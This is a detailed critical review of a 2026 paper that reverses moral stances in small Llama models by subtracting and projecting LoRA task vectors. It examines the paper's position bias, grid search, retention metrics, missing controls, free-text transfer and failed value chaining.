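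They then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to follow whichever value the prompt named, and its accuracy on conflicting cases rose from 18.0% to 77.8%. This is an obvious alternative to editing weights, because a single trained model can take either stance on request. Agarwal and Choudhury don't try it on their dilemmas. Each of their Llama models learns one fixed stance, which the prompt never mentions.

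### The Llama models before training

Without a stance, both Llama 3.2 models (1 and 3 billion parameters) chose each value about half the time. They usually picked the first option, though in some cases, mainly in Arabic, they picked the second. Llama models commonly favour the first option, and *SCOPE* (2025) reports this on tests with four and five options.

Agarwal and Choudhury say the models chose almost at random because they can't reason about ethics. But a prompt with no stance has no right answer, so a score of 50% can't show this. A strong position bias would also hide any weak preference the models had.

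Much of this behaviour has a simpler explanation. The paper names the raw versions of the models, not the "Instruct" versions, and a raw model has had little practice in following a request to return only "A" or "B".

The scoring may also exaggerate the bias. When a reply was longer than one letter, the researchers counted the first "A" or "B" that stood alone. If they applied this rule literally, a reply that began "A teenager should..." would count as choosing the first option.

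### Training the stances

They then trained a separate model for each stance and language, using the 3,200 training dilemmas.

LoRA changed the query, key and value matrices in every attention layer, with rank r = 4 and α = 8 for the 1B model, and r = 16 and α = 16 for the 3B model. It trained about 590,000 parameters in the smaller model and 6.4 million in the larger one. Training took five passes through the data in batches of eight, or 2,000 updates in total, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.01.

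For DPO, they used the same matrices and ranks, with the correct letter as the preferred answer and the other letter as the rejected one. They set β to 0.1 and repeated the training with three random seeds.

Supervised fine-tuning produced at least 98% accuracy on the machine-written test dilemmas for every pair and language, and above 90% on the gold set. The position bias disappeared. DPO did almost as well, so the DPO models must have learned enough of the answer format as a side effect to include the right letter in their replies.

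These results show that a small model can learn to sort such options by value, but how it does so is less clear. On honesty over justice in Hindi, the 1B model scored at least 98%, while GPT-5-mini scored 61.8% with the stance spelled out. The 1B model more likely learned how this dataset marks the honest option, which GPT-5-mini had no chance to learn, than came to understand honesty better.

Agarwal and Choudhury take the gold-set results as confirmation that the models don't rely on surface features. The results are evidence that the models learned more than GPT-4o's phrasing. But people who write a dilemma about honesty also tend to use words such as "tell", "admit" and "truth", so more general word cues would carry over to the gold set. A classifier that only counts words, trained on the same dilemmas, would show how much accuracy is possible from such cues alone. If it scored 95%, the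 trained models' accuracy would be weak evidence that they had learned anything as abstract as a value.

### What else the task vector contains

Fine-tuning took the Llama models from picking mostly by position to picking almost entirely by stance. The task vector therefore captures both the new preference and the loss of the position bias.

A weight change can remove much of a model's position bias without encoding which answers are right, let alone anything about honesty or justice. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis et al., 2025) used LoRA with a rank of 1 to make a model less sensitive to the order of options. The loss penalises differences in the probability that an option receives in different positions, and an extra term keeps the model from avoiding the penalty by giving every option the same probability. The training used no correct answers, yet it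 reduced the paper's measure of bias by 58% on average.

A toy model shows why this matters for reversing a stance. Let z be a model's score for the letter A minus its score for B, and write

z = b + tv

where b is the position bias and v is the preference for honesty. The sign t is +1 when the honest option comes first and −1 when it comes second. The model answers A if z is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose the base model has b = 3 and v = 0, and that training removes the bias and sets v to 4 or −4, depending on the stance.

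| Model | b | v | Choice when honest option is first | Choice when honest option is second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 0 | A (honest) | A (just) |
| Trained for honesty | 0 | 4 | A (honest) | B (honest) |
| Trained for justice | 0 | −4 | B (just) | A (just) |
| Full reversal of the honesty model | 6 | −4 | A (honest) | A (just) |

Training for honesty changes b by −3 and v by +4. Subtracting both changes from the base model gives b = 6 and v = −4. The preference has reversed, but the doubled position bias outweighs it, so the model answers A every time and scores 50%.

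The real models produced garbage instead of a series of A's, so the answer format probably broke down as well. A successful edit would have to reverse only the change in v, keeping the answer format and the change of −3 in b.

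## The 2026 method: projecting out the instruction vector, step by step

Agarwal and Choudhury began with full reversal, subtracting a stance's whole task vector Δ from θ0. The resulting model produced invalid replies instead of the opposite answers. They do not report its accuracy, the number of invalid replies or any sample output, and they do not mention trying to subtract less than the whole vector.

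They believe that Δ contains an instruction-following part as well as a preference, and that θ0 − Δ therefore follows instructions even worse than the base model does. To reverse only the preference, they estimated the instruction-following part from models trained on other values.

### The algorithm

The method starts from four models: the base model, the model whose stance they want to reverse, and an opposed pair trained on a different pair of values. To reverse honesty (A) over justice (B), with autonomy as C, the steps are:

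1. Compute the task vector of the stance, Δ = θ_AB − θ0.
2. Average the task vectors of the opposed pair to get the instruction vector, I = ½(Δ_BC + Δ_CB).
3. Compute α = Δ·I / I·I and subtract that much of the instruction vector from Δ. The remainder, P = Δ − αI, is the preference-only vector.
4. Build the edited model, θ0 + γ1I − γ2P.

The average in step 2 keeps what the two models share and cancels what switches sign with the labels, as the half-sums did in the previous methods. Because the dataset has only three values, any other pair of values shares one with the stance, so the two opposed models here also learned about justice.

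There is some evidence that averaging LoRA changes preserves a skill they share. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 LoRA changes to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on one Wikipedia article and questions about it. Every change made the model better at finding answers in a text included in the prompt, and also taught it some facts from the article used in training. Merging 16 or more changes kept 87% to 89% of the improvement at answering with the article in the prompt, but only 12% to 16% of the improvement at recalling facts without it. Averaging only the two changes from the opposed pair filters out much less, though. Anything that only one of the two models learned stays in I at half strength, unless the other model learned its opposite.

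In step 3, αI is the multiple of I closest to Δ. (This α is unrelated to LoRA's scaling factor, which has the same symbol.) The dot products are taken over all the weights together, so the whole model has a single α. P is at right angles to I by construction.

Step 4 adds I as well as subtracting P because the base model is bad at following the instructions, and subtracting P alone isn't supposed to change that. P has no component along I, so γ1 alone determines how far the model moves along I. The edit combines three LoRA changes, so its rank in each matrix can be as high as 12 for the 1B model and 48 for the 3B model, three times the rank of a single change.

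With γ1 = 1 and γ2 = 0, the edited model is halfway between the two models of the opposed pair. If the instruction vector I contains only instruction-following, this halfway model should reply with a letter, ignore the order of the options and have no stance on any pair of values. Checking this would be an easy test of the method's main assumption, but Agarwal and Choudhury don't report doing so.

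### Choosing the mixing weights

The algorithm doesn't determine γ1 and γ2, so Agarwal and Choudhury searched for them. They tried γ1 from 0 to 3 and γ2 from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.3, which gives 11 × 7 = 77 edited models, and measured each model's accuracy on the 400 development dilemmas. They then searched around the best point in steps of 0.1. The best values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8 for γ1 and between 0.3 and 0.7 for γ2.

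The upper end of the range for γ1 was unlikely to be useful. In *DisTaC* (2025), stretching a task vector beyond its trained length quickly lowered an image classifier's accuracy, and at three times that length the classifier did worse than the base model on all eight tasks.

The exact best values probably don't mean much. At 90% accuracy, a score on 400 dilemmas has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the search can't reliably rank neighbouring points on the grid.

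### A worked example

Suppose only three directions in weight space matter: answering in the right format, preferring honesty to justice, and preferring justice to autonomy. Training for honesty over justice gives Δ = (2, 1, 0). The opposed pair has task vectors (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), so their average is I = (2, 0, 0).

Then Δ·I = 4 and I·I = 4, so α = 1 and P = (2, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0), which leaves only the preference. The table shows how far each model is from the base model in each direction.

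| Model | Format | Honesty over justice | Justice over autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for honesty over justice | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained for justice over honesty | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Full reversal | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Edited, γ1 = γ2 = 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Edited, γ1 = γ2 = 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Full reversal produces the right preference but ruins the format. Setting both weights to 1 exactly reproduces the model trained for justice, while setting both to 0.5 moves the model half as far along each direction.

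Weights of 0.5 may be enough, because accuracy depends only on which letter the model picks. In the earlier toy model of position bias, the base model had a position bias of 3 and no preference, and honesty training changed the bias by −3 and the preference by +4. If I contains the change in bias and P the change in preference, the edited model has a bias of 3(1 − γ1) and a preference of −4γ2. It chooses justice in either order whenever 4γ2 is greater than 3|1 − γ1|. This condition holds when both weights are 0.5 (2 is greater than 1.5) or 1, but not when both are 0.3. All pairs that meet it score 100%, so moderate weights can tie with larger ones.

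### When the instruction vector contains some preference

The example assumed a perfect instruction vector. Now suppose the dilemmas about justice and autonomy made both models in the opposed pair slightly more inclined towards honesty, whatever their labels. Averaging does not cancel this shared shift, so I = (2, 0.4, 0).

Now Δ·I = 4.4 and I·I = 4.16, so α is about 1.06 and P is about (−0.12, 0.58, 0). The projection has removed 42% of the preference, which it should have kept in full.

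Contamination weakens the edit a second time, because adding I also adds some preference for honesty. With γ1 = γ2 = 0.5, the edited model is at about (1.06, −0.09, 0), so the reversal is almost gone. Raising γ2 to 1.2 brings it to (1.14, −0.49, 0), close to the result with the perfect instruction vector. Because the grid search can correct for a contaminated instruction vector in this way, a successful edit is weaker evidence that the vector contained only instruction-following.

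A search that uses only dilemmas about honesty and justice can't correct for everything. Suppose instead that the base model already leaned towards justice over autonomy, so that training for justice changed it less than training for autonomy did. The opposed pair might then be (2, 0, 0.6) and (2, 0, −1), with an average of (2, 0, −0.2). With both mixing weights at 0.5, the edited model is at about (0.99, −0.5, −0.2). It has the right stance on honesty and justice, but it also has a slight new preference for autonomy over justice, which the search can't detect.

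### The projection reaches no new models

Multiplying out the last step of the algorithm gives

θ0 + γ1I − γ2(Δ − αI) = θ0 + (γ1 + αγ2)I − γ2Δ

The right-hand side adds a multiple of I and subtracts a multiple of Δ. Conversely, any model of the form θ0 + aI − bΔ equals the algorithm's model with γ2 = b and γ1 = a − αb.

If both weights can take any value, the method can therefore reach exactly the same models with or without the projection. Changing α to 0 or 5 would not change which models it can reach. In the first worked example, the edited model with γ1 = γ2 = 0.5 is θ0 + I − 0.5Δ = (2, 0, 0) − (1, 0.5, 0) = (1, −0.5, 0), as before.

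In this form, the method adds the format skill from models that already have it, then subtracts part of the stance's task vector, which also removes some of that skill. The edit works if enough of the skill remains.

The projection does change the coordinates of the search. γ1 then measures the total movement along I, and changing γ2 doesn't affect that movement. Increasing b without the projection also moves the model backwards along I, so one has to raise a to compensate.

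The new coordinates also change which models a limited grid covers. Since γ1 is never negative, the search excludes any model with a negative component along I relative to the base model. Full reversal corresponds to γ1 = −α and γ2 = 1, so it's outside the grid when α is positive. A search over a from 0 to 3 and b from 0 to 2 would include full reversal and some other bad models, but it would also cover the region where Agarwal and Choudhury found their best weights, as long as α is between about −0.4 and 3.1. The projection may make the search tidier, but a reversal is probably possible without it.

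The same thing is easy to miss in related methods. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes UNLEARN, which makes a weight change T orthogonal to related tasks, layer by layer, and then subtracts a mixture of the result, T′, and the original:

W − μT′ − (1 − μ)T = W − T + μ(T − T′)

Here μ is between 0 and 1. The right-hand side subtracts the whole change and then adds back a fraction μ of the part that the projection removed.

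### The missing comparison

Projection matters more when an edit has only one adjustable strength. The models θ0 − λΔ lie on one line and the models θ0 − λP on another, so no choice of λ turns one edit into the other (unless α is zero). *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes a similar comparison for activation edits that make a model forget certain documents. One version pushed the activations along the plain difference between material to forget and material to keep. The other first projected out the direction of the material to keep. As the strength increased, the text of 1B and 3B models became incoherent sooner with the plain version, and the projected version was more stable on every model tested.

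Agarwal and Choudhury report no comparison of their method with and without the projection. They compare the complete method, with two tuned weights, to full reversal at a fixed strength of 1. Their method differs from this baseline in that it adds I, uses the projection, and adjusts the strength. Judging by the algebra, removing only the projection and searching over a and b would probably make little difference. Removing I as well and searching over λ in θ0 − λΔ would be more informative.

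Tuning λ has been standard since the first paper on task vectors. In CLIP experiments, Ilharco and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and chose the largest value at which the model kept at least 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. That rule protects the model's other abilities, whereas a search on the development dilemmas selects only for the new stance. Ilharco and colleagues also found that subtraction lowered accuracy most on the tasks where fine-tuning had raised it most. Stance training raised the Llama models' accuracy from about 50% to at least 98%, so by this measure a stance should be a good candidate for subtraction.

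The strength at which a task vector is subtracted can make a large difference. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted task vectors from a robot-control model that had already learned ten skills. Subtracting the whole vector for one skill, a strength of 1, eliminated that skill but also reduced the average success rate on three others to 38%. At a strength of 0.75, the target skill still never succeeded, while the other three succeeded about 75% of the time. At 1.5, every skill failed.

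For the Llama models, the toy example predicts that tuning the subtraction strength λ won't help by itself. Subtracting λ times the honesty vector gives a position bias of 3 + 3λ and a preference of −4λ, so the preference outweighs the bias only if λ is greater than 3. If scaled subtraction failed at every reasonable strength, that would support Agarwal and Choudhury's explanation of the garbage responses. If it worked at 0.3 or 0.5, that would mean full reversal was too strong, and the method would need neither the instruction vector nor the opposed pair.

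Wang and colleagues tested projections when removing two robot skills at once. They made the two skill vectors orthogonal to each other or to the vectors for the skills they wanted to keep. At full strength, the model still lost every skill. At half strength, it kept a control skill but still succeeded at the two target skills 15% to 40% of the time. Removing two skills is harder than reversing a single stance, but the results show that orthogonal weight changes don't always have separate effects.

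### Whether the projection removes anything

α may be close to zero, in which case P is almost identical to Δ. This could happen because of how LoRA initialises its weight change BA, with B at zero and A at random. If A stays near its starting point, plain gradient descent produces a change proportional to GAᵀA, where G is the gradient for the full matrix. Multiplying by AᵀA roughly projects G onto a random r-dimensional subspace of the matrix's d-dimensional input space.

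Two models with different random starts keep different parts of the gradient. Pulici and colleagues calculate that even if the gradients are identical, the cosine similarity between the two models' changes is only about r/d. For the Llama models in the dilemma experiments, this is 4/2,048 (about 0.002) for the 1B model and 16/3,072 (about 0.005) for the 3B model. If all the task vectors are equally long and have these cosines with one another, α is about 0.004 for the 1B model and 0.01 for the 3B model. The projection would then leave nearly all of the stance's instruction-following in P.

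In practice, training also moves A, so the similarity can be higher. Pulici and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.0066 between their 150 weight changes, which is nearly four times what the formula gives for their set-up but still tiny. Yet when an article was in the prompt, a change trained on a different article from the same field gave, on average, 88% of the improvement that the article's own change gave. Two weight changes can therefore give a model almost the same skill while being almost perpendicular, and a projection can't remove a shared skill that doesn't appear as a shared direction.

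Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, found much higher similarity in image classifiers. When they trained the same model on the same task from different random starts, the average cosine was 0.424, whereas r/d would give 0.02. How far training moves A evidently depends on the model, the task and the settings.

The problem would largely disappear if every Llama model began with the same random A matrix, but Agarwal and Choudhury state only that the LoRA matrices start from a standard normal distribution. They also don't report α, a single number that would show how much the projection removed.

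They argue that the moderate best values of γ1 and γ2 suggest that preference is "largely orthogonal to instruction-following ability", but these mixing weights aren't evidence about the angle between Δ and I. P is orthogonal to I because the algorithm makes it so, and this doesn't show that P is free of instruction-following. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing the outputs of merged LoRA modules to be orthogonal didn't separate the concepts the modules had learned.

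### One α for every layer

Even if the task vectors overlap substantially, a single α can hide it. Let Δ_l and I_l be the parts of the two vectors in layer l, and let α_l be the value that a separate projection in that layer would use. Then

α = Σ (|I_l|² / |I|²) α_l

so α is an average over the layers, and layers where the instruction vector is longer have more weight.

For example, a model might have two layers, each with one direction for format and one for preference. The instruction vector is (1, 0) in both layers. The stance's task vector is (1, 1) in the first layer and (−1, 1) in the second. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.71 in the first layer and −0.71 in the second, so they overlap strongly in both. But α_1 = 1 and α_2 = −1 average to 0, so the projection removes nothing.

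| Edit, γ1 = γ2 = 0.5 | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| One α for the whole model | (0, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| A separate α for each layer | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

With one α, the first layer gets no improvement in format and the second gets twice the intended improvement. No choice of γ1 and γ2 can fix this, because getting 0.5 for format in both layers would require a − b and a + b to both equal 0.5, which makes b zero and leaves the preference unchanged.

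Some of the earlier methods use a separate projection in each layer, which lets them reach models that the 2026 method can't. Each layer gets its own multiple of I, but the whole model still has only two mixing weights to tune, so the projection is no longer just a change of coordinates.

Opposite signs are an extreme case and may be rare when all the models learn the same answer format. It seems more likely that α_l would be something like 0.5 in some layers and 1.5 in others. The average would be about right, but the projection would remove too little in some layers and too much in others.

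Model merging offers some indirect evidence that finer coefficients help. *CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined five specialised versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using a separate coefficient for each model and weight tensor, and got a better average score than every other merging method it tested. However, it trained these 1,445 coefficients to favour the specialised models' answers over those of a plain merge, so the training may also have contributed to the improvement. A separate α for each layer needs no training because the formula gives its value.

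### How much training the method saves

Getting both stances for k pairs of values normally requires training 2k models. This method requires k + 1, with one model for one stance of each pair and one extra model to complete an opposed pair. That is four models instead of six for the three pairs here, and 11 instead of 20 for ten pairs. The method does not reduce the number for a single pair, because the opposed pair has to come from other values.

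With separate models for each of the five languages, the full set would take 20 models instead of 30. Agarwal and Choudhury don't report whether an instruction vector from one language works in another. If it does, the number could be even lower.

The method doesn't save any labelling, because swapping the existing labels provides all 3,200 training examples for the opposite stance. The search for the mixing weights already uses swapped labels for the 400 development dilemmas.

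It may not save much computing either. Training one more model takes five passes through 3,200 dilemmas, or 16,000 training examples. The coarse search tests 77 models on 400 dilemmas each, or 30,800 test examples. A training example takes roughly two to three times as much computing as a test example, so the coarse search alone takes nearly as much computing as the training run it replaces, though it needs less memory. Using the same mixing weights for every stance would avoid most of this computation. The narrow range of best values suggests that fixed weights of about 0.5 might work reasonably well, but Agarwal and Choudhury report results only for the best weights found in each case.

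## 2026: how well the stance flips, and what else could explain it

The edited models took the opposite stance in every case that Agarwal and Choudhury report, though some did so much more reliably than others. They measure retention, which is the edited model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained directly on the stance. For the 1B Llama model, retention was at least 93% on the justice and autonomy pair and at least 80% on the other two pairs. For the 3B model, it was at least 97% except on the honesty and justice pair in Hindi, where it was 85%.

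The paper summarises the 3B results in three ways. The results section gives 98% or more for two of the pairs, a later section gives 97% or more for everything except the Hindi case, and the conclusion gives 96% or more "in most cases". These summaries are compatible, and the differences are small, since one percentage point is four of the 400 test dilemmas.

### Retention and accuracy

Retention makes weak results look better than they are, because a model that guesses still gets 50% accuracy. Direct training reached about 98%, so guessing gives a retention of 50/98, or 51%. A model that kept its old stance would score about 2%. The table converts retention into accuracy, assuming the trained model scores exactly 98%. The last column rescales accuracy so that guessing is 0% and the trained model is 100%.

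| Retention | Accuracy | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 97% | 95% | 94% |
| 93% | 91% | 86% |
| 85% | 83% | 69% |
| 80% | 78% | 59% |
| 51% (coin flip) | 50% | 0% |
| 2% (old stance) | 2% | −100% |

The weakest 1B results therefore recover only about 59% of what training would have gained. They are still clear reversals, because an edit that only removed the model's stance would have scored about 50%, and an accuracy of 78% on 400 dilemmas has a margin of error of about four points.

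The paper doesn't report what such a model does in the other 22% of dilemmas. It could be choosing the option it was trained to choose, replying without a valid letter, or reverting to the base model's position bias.

The toy model of position bias shows how the last of these could happen. With both mixing weights at 0.5, the edited model had a remaining bias of 1.5 towards the first option and a preference of 2 for justice. It picks the just option by a margin of 3.5 when that option comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. If the preference were slightly weaker on some dilemmas, the model would get those wrong only when the just option came second. An accuracy of 78% could then be the average of 100% when the just option comes first and 56% when it comes second. Huang's formulas would give this model a stance of 0.56 and a position bias of 0.44.

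Agarwal and Choudhury tracked how often models picked each answer position, but they don't report these counts for the edited models. A larger γ1 should reduce any leftover position bias. The grid search could have selected a larger value but didn't, so position bias is probably not the whole explanation.

With the best mixing weights (0.3 to 0.8 for γ1 and 0.3 to 0.7 for γ2), the edit moves the model backwards along the preference-only vector about half as far as training moved it forwards. Accuracy depends only on which letter the model gives, so it can't show whether the new preference is as strong as a trained one.

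Each stance has two opposed pairs of models that could be used to reverse it. To reverse honesty over justice, for example, one can average the two justice–autonomy models or the two autonomy–honesty models. Agarwal and Choudhury call the performance "quite resilient" to this choice, which fits their account, since the two averages should share the answer format and little else. But the test isn't demanding, because both pairs share a value with the stance, and a separate search for the mixing weights can compensate for differences between them. Using an instruction vector from models trained on a morally neutral choice, such as which of two sentences mentions an animal, would be more convincing.

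The weakest 3B result is on the same value pair and language where GPT-5-mini did worst when told which value to prefer. Poor translation can't fully explain this result, because training directly on the Hindi dilemmas worked almost perfectly.

### How much the human-written dilemmas add

The directly trained models scored at least 90% on the gold set, or 18 of the 20 dilemmas for each pair. Agarwal and Choudhury describe the edited models' results on it as comparable to those on the machine-written test.

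In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual error bars, based on the central limit theorem, tend to be far too narrow for small tests. They can also include impossible scores. For 18 correct answers out of 20, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 77% to 103%, while the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 70% to 97%. For 20 out of 20, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

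The edited models' results call for even more caution. Suppose a trained model gets 19 dilemmas right and the edited one gets 15. Retention is then 79%. The edited model's accuracy is 75%, with an interval of 53% to 89%, which barely excludes guessing. A single dilemma changes retention by about five points, so the gold set can support the claim that a stance has flipped, but it can't distinguish a retention of 85% from one of 97%. Testing in five languages adds little, because the stories are the same in each.

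Agarwal and Choudhury acknowledge the problem in their limitations section, where they call the gold-set results "preliminary evidence of transfer". That description is more accurate than the confident one in their conclusion.

### Missing controls

The paper includes only one other method of reversing a stance, full reversal. It lacks a version without the projection and several simple comparisons, some of which would take no extra work.

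The coarse grid search tried zero for each mixing weight, so it must have included ten models with only the instruction vector added and six with only the preference-only vector subtracted. The first group should score about 50% under either stance. If some of those models already favoured justice over honesty, the instruction vector would be supplying part of the new stance. If the second group worked well, the edit wouldn't need the instruction vector. The paper doesn't report scores for either group.

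Adding a random vector of the same size, as in the first experiments with CLIP and GPT-2, would test whether the direction of the edit matters. It almost certainly does, because neither luck nor the search over 77 models can explain accuracies of 78% to 96%. If all 77 models were guessing, the best would score about 56% on the 400 development dilemmas and then about 50% on the test set.

The search uses 400 labelled examples of the target stance, which weakens the claim that the model acquires it without training. Agarwal and Choudhury list this dependence among their limitations. A fair comparison would train the stance directly on the same 400 examples, and such training might work very well. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on two-option questions about cultural values. The model chose the trained side on nearly all new questions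 well before it finished its first pass through the roughly 450 to 500 training examples. The small Llama 3.2 models may learn more slowly, but if 400 examples were enough for them too, the edit would not save any labelled data compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Fixed mixing weights that worked for every stance would avoid this objection, because a new stance would need no labelled examples.

There is also no test of what else the edit changes. Earlier papers on task vectors measured accuracy on unrelated images, general knowledge or school mathematics, and sometimes found serious damage, such as when the edit against hallucination wiped out Llama's mathematical ability. An edit at half strength to three kinds of attention matrix may well do less damage, but the dilemma test wouldn't reveal it, because a model that wrote the right letter followed by nonsense would still get full marks.

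Multiple-choice scores can also hide a model's failure to answer in the required format. Dierking and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answer letters, and by that measure their trained Llama models chose the trained side every time. But in three of the 12 models, the two letters together had almost no probability, so those models would hardly ever have replied with either.

### The limits of a two-option test

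An easier way to get the opposite stance on this test is to swap the honesty-first model's answers, reading every A as B and every B as A. If the model is right 98% of the time under one stance, the swapped answers are right 98% of the time under the other, because there are only two options. This gives 100% retention without editing any weights.

A weight edit is useful only if it does something that swapping the answer letters can't, such as changing the model's open-ended answers. Forced-choice accuracy doesn't measure this. The edit might work by inverting the model's answers, so that the model still identifies the honest option but gives the other letter. The instruction vector should protect against this, since both models in the opposed pair learned to give the letter of the option they favoured. A few factual questions in the same format would settle whether the edit inverts answers,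 because a model that did this would get them wrong.

A successful reversal is hardly evidence that the vector contains a value rather than a word cue, because it is about equally likely in either case. Suppose the honesty-first model had learned only to pick options with words such as "tell" and "admit". Reversing that habit would produce a model that avoids those words, and it would score just as well on justice over honesty. The projection wouldn't remove the habit either, as there is no reason to expect models trained on justice and autonomy to share it. Agarwal and Choudhury nevertheless present the reversal as a way to separate abstract values from correlations in the training data, and conclude that a value can be a vector "decoupled from the wordings of the training templates". The gold set is better evidence for that conclusion, but it is small and may contain the same cues.

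Similarly, an activation steering vector can change a model's behaviour as intended without fitting the expected relations between values. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 20 human values and compared the angles between them with a psychological theory that arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones close together. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, vectors computed from differences in activations matched the theory with a rank correlation of up to 0.51. Vectors optimised to produce the desired output steered the model about as well, but their correlations with the theory were only 0.03 to 0.12.

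Even if the edit does act on values, it is unclear which one. Subtracting a preference for honesty over justice might make a model prefer just options, or it might make it avoid honest ones. These rules give the same answer to every dilemma in the test, but they differ on the other two sets that Agarwal and Choudhury built:

| Dilemma | "Prefer the just option" | "Avoid the honest option" |
|---|---|---|
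| Honesty v. justice | Just | Just |
| Justice v. autonomy | Just | No preference |
| Autonomy v. honesty | No preference | Autonomy |

Running the edited honesty–justice models on those two sets would distinguish the rules without new data or training. The paper doesn't report this test.

A forced choice can also make a weak preference look firm. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare pairs of values and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two options made up between 48% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. Excluding them made the comparisons much better at predicting forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, Llama models still mostly picked a side, whereas some small Mistral models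 almost never did.

Other models often choose neither side when they have a better option. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, 15 models chose among the two original actions, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. They picked one of the two added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the gap may not be due to who wrote them. People picked an added option about 60% of the time in both groups. A model whose stance between honesty and justice had been perfectly reversed could therefore still rarely act on it when a compromise is available.

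Agarwal and Choudhury accept much of this. They limit their claims to behaviour on dilemmas defined this way, and say the benchmark tests whether a model adheres to a stance, which is narrower than general moral reasoning.

### From letters to free text

In the dilemma experiments, the model never writes an answer in its own words. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that training on forced choices can change free text, but usually by less than one would expect from the multiple-choice scores.

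Dierking and colleagues provide the closest comparison. Each of their questions describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, which reflect opposite sides of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1 towards each side of six dimensions. Then they gave the copies new questions without the options and had another model rate the written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is furthest towards the trained side.

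On multiple-choice questions, the trained models chose the trained side 100% of the time. In free text, the average rating rose from 4.00 to 6.09, about 70% of the way to the top of the scale. That is a large shift for models trained only on two-option questions.

The two formats differed more when a prompt told the models which side to take. Before training, Llama followed instructions for both sides on 88% of the multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so on only 0.9%, because it nearly always chose the trained side. Yet when told to argue for the untrained side in free text, it still leaned toward that side. Its average rating for following that instruction fell from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 4 means that the answer ignored the instruction. The multiple-choice results alone would suggest that the models had almost completely lost the other point of view.

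This training was also closer to free text than the dilemma training, because it raised the probability of the whole sentence describing the chosen action. The dilemma training taught the Llama 3.2 models to output one letter, which may carry over less to free text.

Training models to answer with a single number has produced smaller effects. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give the lowest rating, on a scale of 1 to 6, to statements that expressed a particular value. They then gave the models Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Judgements shifted in the expected direction by an average of 5%, 11% and 18.5% in the three models. For conformity, judgements shifted slightly in the wrong direction in all three, although the ratings had changed as intended. The models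 still chose from three fixed verdicts, so this test is only a step towards free text.

Nie and colleagues used a control that would suit the dilemma models. They compared each edited model with one trained on the same prompts with the original ratings. Both models had equal training in the answer format, so the difference between them came from the changed ratings.

For large models not trained on a stance, the two formats can agree well. Huang had frontier models state their decisions on moral dilemmas in their own words, and the models committed to one of the two courses of action in 97.5% of replies. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with binary answers balanced for order and wording. However, the prompt still described both courses of action, and agreement may be lower when the choice is more open. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models questions such as which painting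 they would save from a fire, and the largest ones named the outcome they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time.

Small models seem less consistent. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on everyday dilemmas. They inferred each model's values from its short decisions, then from the order of the arguments in its longer answers, and found only a weak correlation between the two. This may be partly due to the second measure, because longer answers with different numbers of arguments also agreed poorly with each other. *GYROval* describes the wider literature as divided: some researchers find that values look similar in both formats, while others find stronger cultural alignment without fixed options.

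None of these studies edited a stance by subtracting it. The closest evidence comes from work on preference vectors, where negative coefficients made Llama-3.1-8B's written answers less helpful or less harmless, as intended. Subtraction can therefore reverse a preference in free text, at least when the original models learned it from full written answers.

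## 2026: why value directions do not chain, and whether they are specific to one value

Reversing a stance takes one preference-only vector. Agarwal and Choudhury also tested whether two could be combined. A model that ranks honesty over justice and justice over autonomy ought to rank honesty over autonomy, so they combined the vectors for the first two preferences and tested the result on dilemmas between honesty and autonomy. Even after an extensive search for the best coefficients, the combined models scored close to random. To find out why, they measured the angles between the preference-only vectors, which were all above 80°. They conclude that preferences can be reversed one at a time but not combined.

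Reversing the vector for one of the trained stances, autonomy over honesty, produced models that mostly preferred honesty to autonomy, so a suitable weight change exists. Adding the vectors for the other two stances does not work as well.

A score near 50% could also reflect position bias, since the raw Llama models score about 50% by picking the first option. The reversal method adds an instruction vector to fix this, but the description of the chaining test mentions only coefficients for the preference vectors. If Agarwal and Choudhury left the instruction vector out, position bias could be hiding a preference in the combined models. They don't report how often these models picked each position.

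### What an additive geometry predicts

Chaining would work if each value had its own vector in weight space and each stance were the difference between two of them. Let a, b and c be the vectors for honesty, justice and autonomy. The three trained stances run in a cycle:

- honesty over justice: P_AB = a − b
- justice over autonomy: P_BC = b − c
- autonomy over honesty: P_CA = c − a

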